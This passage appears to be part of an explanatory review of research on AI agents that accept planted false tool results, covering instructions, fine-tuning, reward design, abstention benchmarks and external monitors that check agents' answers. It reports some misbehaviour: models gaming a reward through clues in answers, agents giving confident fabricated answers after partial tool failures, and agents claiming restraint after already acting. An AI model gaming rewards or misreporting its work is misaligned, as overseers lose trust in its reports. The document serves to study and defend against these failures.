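The easiest way to teach agents to verify is to put it in their instructions. Yang and colleagues planted false values in search results, sub-agents' summaries and program output, and tried three instructions on six models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The *Compare* instruction was to compare the central claim with the task and with what the agent already knew. *Verify* was to make a different follow-up query, seeking independent counterevidence, whenever a result conflicted with the agent's knowledge. *Disclose* was to state competing claims and the basis for each.

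The table gives averages for the six models. "Correct" is accuracy when the tool was right, and "adopted" is the adoption rate when it was wrong. For the sub-agent, "correct" means the final summary kept the document's true main claim.

| Result | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: correct | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adopted | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
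| Sub-agent: correct | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adopted | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: correct | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adopted | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

*Verify* has the best balance, because it lowered adoption with all three tools and barely reduced accuracy. However, the search figures overstate the effect of all three instructions, because the instructions also changed which questions counted towards the adoption rate. On questions where the false answer reached the agent both with and without the instruction, adoption fell by 5.3 points for *Compare*, 4.0 for *Verify* and 2.9 for *Disclose*.

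Nearly all of the drop in search accuracy under the *Compare* instruction came from one model. Qwen3-30B fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than a percentage point. In the runs with planted answers, Qwen3-30B received the false answer on only 204 of 418 questions (49%), compared with about 90% of runs without the instruction. It had probably begun to answer from memory instead of searching.

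Comparing a claim with memory helps only if the agent remembers the subject well. For sub-agents' summaries of nineteenth-century novels, *Compare* cut the adoption of false claims from 33.0% to 11.4%, although the agents also kept fewer of the true ones. For papers published after the models' training data ended, it cut adoption only from 58.2% to 54.1%, and *Verify* made no difference. *Compare* would probably also help little with facts such as a supplier's certification date, which an agent is unlikely to remember.

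The *Verify* instruction had little chance to succeed in the experiment because further searches returned the same false answer and the code tool repeated the same error. It might help more when an agent can reach the register. *Disclose* is also hard to judge by adoption, because an agent can repeat a false value and still warn the user about it. Zhang and colleagues tested a general warning that tools may be unreliable, and it also brought only modest gains when search results were misleading.

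Labels on the results had less effect than instructions. Reliability ratings lowered adoption by a few points at most. Yang and colleagues also labeled false results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, and told the agents to consider the source. Average adoption was 72.4% for Wikipedia, 72.2% for Reuters, 72.0% for Reddit and 71.1% for X, so the named source made little difference. The labels had no clear effect when agents weren't told to consider them. The researchers labeled only false results, so the test can't show how many correct answers an agent would reject because of a wrong "low" reliability label.

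### Training on false results

Training changes the model itself. Yang and colleagues tried three common methods on search questions that did not overlap with the test:

- In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example transcripts. One version used 194 successful transcripts in which the search results were correct. A second added 64 in which the agent had resisted a false result.
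- In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the model sees two responses to the same situation and learns to make the better one more likely. The researchers used 327 pairs, each with one response that resisted a false result and one that adopted it.
- In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Each of 452 questions appeared once with correct results and once with false ones, and only a correct answer earned a reward.

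The table shows the change in percentage points for each model, first in accuracy with correct results and then in adoption of false ones. Before training, the adoption rates were 83.1% for Qwen3-30B, 68.8% for gpt-oss-20b and 67.2% for Gemma 4 31B.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| SFT with resistance examples | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
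| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, and by less than five points. Three of the seven decreases in the table had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero: Gemma's after SFT on correct results, and Qwen's after DPO and after SFT with resistance examples. Gemma's decrease came with a clear loss of accuracy.

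The training data partly explain this. In the first SFT version, the tool was right in every example, so training taught the model to follow it. Even in the second, three-quarters of the examples showed an agent succeeding by trusting the tool. All the transcripts came from Qwen models, which may be why the other two models lost more accuracy when trained on them. The data sets were also small, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the scale they tested.

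GRPO has a different weakness. It learns by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward. The researchers sampled four answers per question. If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly after reading false results, all four answers will be wrong in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of groups. In three-quarters of the examples with false results, every result that gave an answer supported the false value. Declining to answer earned no reward either, so a model that did not remember the right value had no way to earn one in these examples.

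Yang and colleagues also used distillation to train Gemma 4 12B to match a teacher model's word choices after correct and false search results. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and was lowest when 80% of the training examples contained false results. Adoption of the planted answer rose slightly, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%. The trained models received the planted answer on far fewer questions than before, which suggests that the training damaged their use of the search tool.

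These models do seem to detect false outputs internally, even when they go on to accept them. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just after the code tool's first reply. It almost perfectly separated correct outputs from false ones that the agent later accepted, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 for all three models. They then shifted the activity in the direction associated with false outputs while the model was writing. A small shift cut Qwen3-30B's adoption of false outputs from 58% to 45% without reducing its accuracy when the tool was right. A shift four times as strong cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy when the tool was right fell to 10%. Even the small shift made Gemma less accurate when the tool was wrong.

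### What the reward teaches

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to do whatever earns the most reward, which may not be what a buyer wants later. Suppose an agent in training earns a reward of 1 for a correct certification date and 0 for a wrong one. Its memory is right 70% of the time. It can also open the register, which always gives the right date but lowers the reward by 0.05 because it takes time. The table gives the average reward for three simple policies.

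| False answers from the service in training | Always accept | Always use memory | Always check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

If the service is never wrong in training, an agent earns full reward by accepting every answer and only loses points by checking. Accepting everything still scores better than checking as long as fewer than 5% of the service's answers are false. An agent trained this way has no reason to open the register, even if it has learned how to.

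Adding false answers creates a different problem if the agent has no reliable way to check answers during training. When 40% of the service's answers are false, the agent does best to ignore the service and use its memory. If it then meets a real service that is right 95% of the time, it will be right only 70% of the time, because it has learned to reject good answers.

When the check works and 20% of answers are false, checking everything is the best of the three policies, though it is wasteful for small orders. To teach an agent when to check, a designer has to vary how often the service errs and how much mistakes and checks cost, and give the agent some sign of each, because otherwise one fixed policy will always earn the most.

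The reward can also encourage the agent to state its uncertainty accurately. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, so a designer can use 1 minus the score as the reward. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being right about a date. Its expected reward is 0.60 if it claims to be certain and 0.67 if it states 90%. Stating 60% gives the highest expected reward, 1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.76.

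Rewarding an agent for admitting uncertainty also weakens its incentive to check. With the plain reward, opening the register raises the agent's expected reward from 0.60 to 0.95. With the Brier reward, it rises only from 0.76 to 0.95, because the agent gets some reward for admitting uncertainty even if it doesn't check. Under the Brier reward, a wrong date stated with zero confidence also earns the full 1, a loophole that Xuan and colleagues closed in their confidence training.

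*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to an earlier step, the decision about calling a tool. Its reward links the model's certainty to whether that decision was correct, and the method improved results on three tool-use benchmarks. It estimates certainty mainly from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, so fluent wording could make an agent seem certain without good reason.

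### Rewards for showing the evidence

Rewarding an agent only for its final answer also rewards lucky guesses and shortcuts. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for citation support. To answer each training question, an agent must find several hidden facts in turn. A language model splits the question into single statements. A statement counts towards this reward only if the agent names the people or things involved, the pages it cites support the statement, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer.

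With their settings, a wrong answer scores 0, however well cited it is. A correct answer scores 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the share of statements that count, measured against the best attempt in the same group. A correct answer with half as much support as the best attempt therefore scores 0.85. The system reads at most 20 cited addresses, so that an agent gains nothing by citing everything it has seen.

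The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters. On BrowseComp, the larger one scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after ordinary GRPO and 24.8% after training with the citation reward. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the scores were 50.8%, 51.1% and 56.3%. Both kinds of training used the same questions, so the reward probably caused the gains.

*DEEPRUBRIC* rewards citations in research reports, where there may be no single correct answer. Its citation reward is 0.6 times a score for how well the sources support the text, plus 0.4 times a score for structure. A report with perfectly formed citations that don't support the text would still earn 0.4.

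Both rewards teach an agent to find and cite supporting text, but neither depends on whether five supporting pages copied the same guess. Marchal and colleagues propose also rewarding agents for judging how much other agents know and how trustworthy they are, and for reviewing the whole "epistemic supply chain" behind a claim. They also suggest penalising an agent that reaches its goal by misleading a person or another agent. They note that current models pursue accuracy mainly as a means to reward, for example by checking that a citation exists because the training checks for it. Their paper does not test any of these proposals.

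### Judging a source by its record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) come close to part of that proposal by training models to judge other agents from their past answers. They first showed that ordinary training doesn't teach this. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, five earlier rounds in which one agent was always right and another always wrong, then a new question with both agents' answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the model got 86.5% of mathematics problems right when it could read the agents' reasoning.

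The researchers then swapped the agents' roles in the last round only, so that the previously reliable agent was wrong. Accuracy fell only to 81.1%, much less than expected if the model had relied on the agents' records. The model had been judging the new answers and largely ignoring the history. When both agents were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%, and to 5.4% for a model that saw their answers without the reasoning.

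Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of each agent. In the second, it receives the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. The model gets an extra reward in the first stage for naming the most reliable agent.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Code, answers only | Code, with reasoning |
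|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One stage, with reward for naming the reliable agent | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two stages | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, with reward for naming the reliable agent | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

The extra reward did harm when the model could see everything at once, including the current answers. The model learned to identify the reliable agent from clues in those answers, so it earned the reward without studying the record. Hiding the current answers during the first stage prevented this.

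The method also helped larger models without any training. In a harder test, three of four agents gave deliberately misleading answers to science questions. Given only the agents' answers, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 90% to 100% and GPT-5.2's from 92.5% to 97.5%. That test had 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points. When the agents were ordinary models of different strengths, results were mixed, and Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 92.5% to 85%.

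A model that trusts an agent for its good record is vulnerable when that record stops applying. With the two-stage method, Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 40% when the researchers swapped the agents' roles. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying too much on an agent that was once reliable. In the experiments, one agent was always a good choice, but a purchasing agent may face two services that both drew on the press release, or one whose provider has just changed the model. It should therefore treat the profile as a starting estimate and keep checking some dates against the register.

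### Knowing when to stop

Sometimes no check settles the matter, and the agent should ask the buyer. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a conflicting record. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

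The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but held back on only 59.1% of the others. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at completing tasks.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. In one case, a file's own data listed its version as 2024, while an official registry listed 2025. The purchasing agent faces the same kind of conflict when the service and the register disagree. In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light only during the work, the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on. More checking would not have helped in those cases, because the agent already had the evidence.

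The order of steps matters too. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent said it had held back, although it had already acted or delivered the result. An agent that buys housings should therefore finish its checks before it sends the order, and software can enforce that sequence.

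Models that were better at completing tasks did not show better restraint. A model that solved one half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other half. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more often, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. This suggests that restraint depends on how a developer trains a model, but the study did not examine training.

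### Training the model or building in the check

A developer can leave verification to the agent's judgement or make it a fixed step. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31 mathematics problems, each with one false tool result. Without any check, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 72.4% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 81.5%. When the software made the agent review its work before accepting an answer, both models reached 100%. When the agent could choose whether to call a verifier, scores ranged from 79.3% to 84.6%.

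The optional verifiers seemed to work when the agents called them, but the agents seldom did, calling one type in 7 of 54 cases and the other in 19 of 55. Forced review made each model wrongly question a correct result once in 31 problems, without lowering accuracy. But the problems were easy enough to solve mentally, and the tool failed only once, so an agent could get the right value by repeating the call. Repeating the call would not correct an error from a service that always uses the same press release.

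In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built checks around four agents, including Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and made their tools fail in realistic ways. When a tool denied them access, the agents usually said they could not complete the task. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. In one run, an agent added up half the rows in a file and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

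One monitor checks each final answer mainly with ordinary code, which looks for the stated values in the tools' output and recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. A language model then judges whether the answer still addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent can revise once. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also checks for problems while the agent works. In runs with a fault, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% with the full monitor, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

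An earlier version left the final verdict to a language model. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, which is a good reason to use code wherever code can decide the verdict. The monitor uses a lot of compute, though, averaging 6.4 extra model calls for every 11 steps the agent takes. Sonnet is also more capable than any of the agents it supervised, so some of the gain may come from its help rather than from the checks.

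Code that compares an answer with a tool's output can't detect errors in that output. Recalculating the total from the same half of the rows would confirm $32,000. In the purchasing case, a program would find "June 2024" in the service's reply and approve the answer. The program has to compare the date with the register instead, so someone must have decided beforehand that the register is the right record.

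*CalVerT* (2026) combines the two approaches. Before each step, it shows the agent a calibrated estimate of how likely its current answer is to be right and a score for how well the evidence supports that answer. The agent then decides, without set thresholds, whether to answer, search again, revise or break the question into parts. The system can also supply these scores during reinforcement learning, so that the agent learns how to use them.

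Marchal and colleagues propose extending external checks to whole networks of agents. Each agent would carry credentials identifying its owner and model version, and would warn its user if a chain of signatures was broken. If two trustworthy agents disagreed, a third could read both logs and decide between them. On request, an agent would explain its reasoning and state what would change its conclusion. Marchal and colleagues caution that long explanations can go unread or create misplaced confidence.

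For now, the evidence favours fixed checks wherever a company knows which fact matters and which record to compare it with. The training methods that Yang and colleagues tried lowered adoption by a few points at best. The forced review and the monitor produced larger gains, though on different tasks and kinds of error. A fixed check also runs every time, and its owner can test it separately.

Training matters more for checks that nobody planned. A rule that compares dates won't detect that the certificate covers only the northern plant unless someone wrote that check into the rule. At least one model already makes such judgements well when it has all the numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 96.9% of Chu and Huang's 324 scenarios, compared with 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B. The purchasing agent's software can require the agent to use the register and follow the steps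 in sequence, but the agent has to read the rest of the entry and stop when something in it doesn't fit the purchase order.
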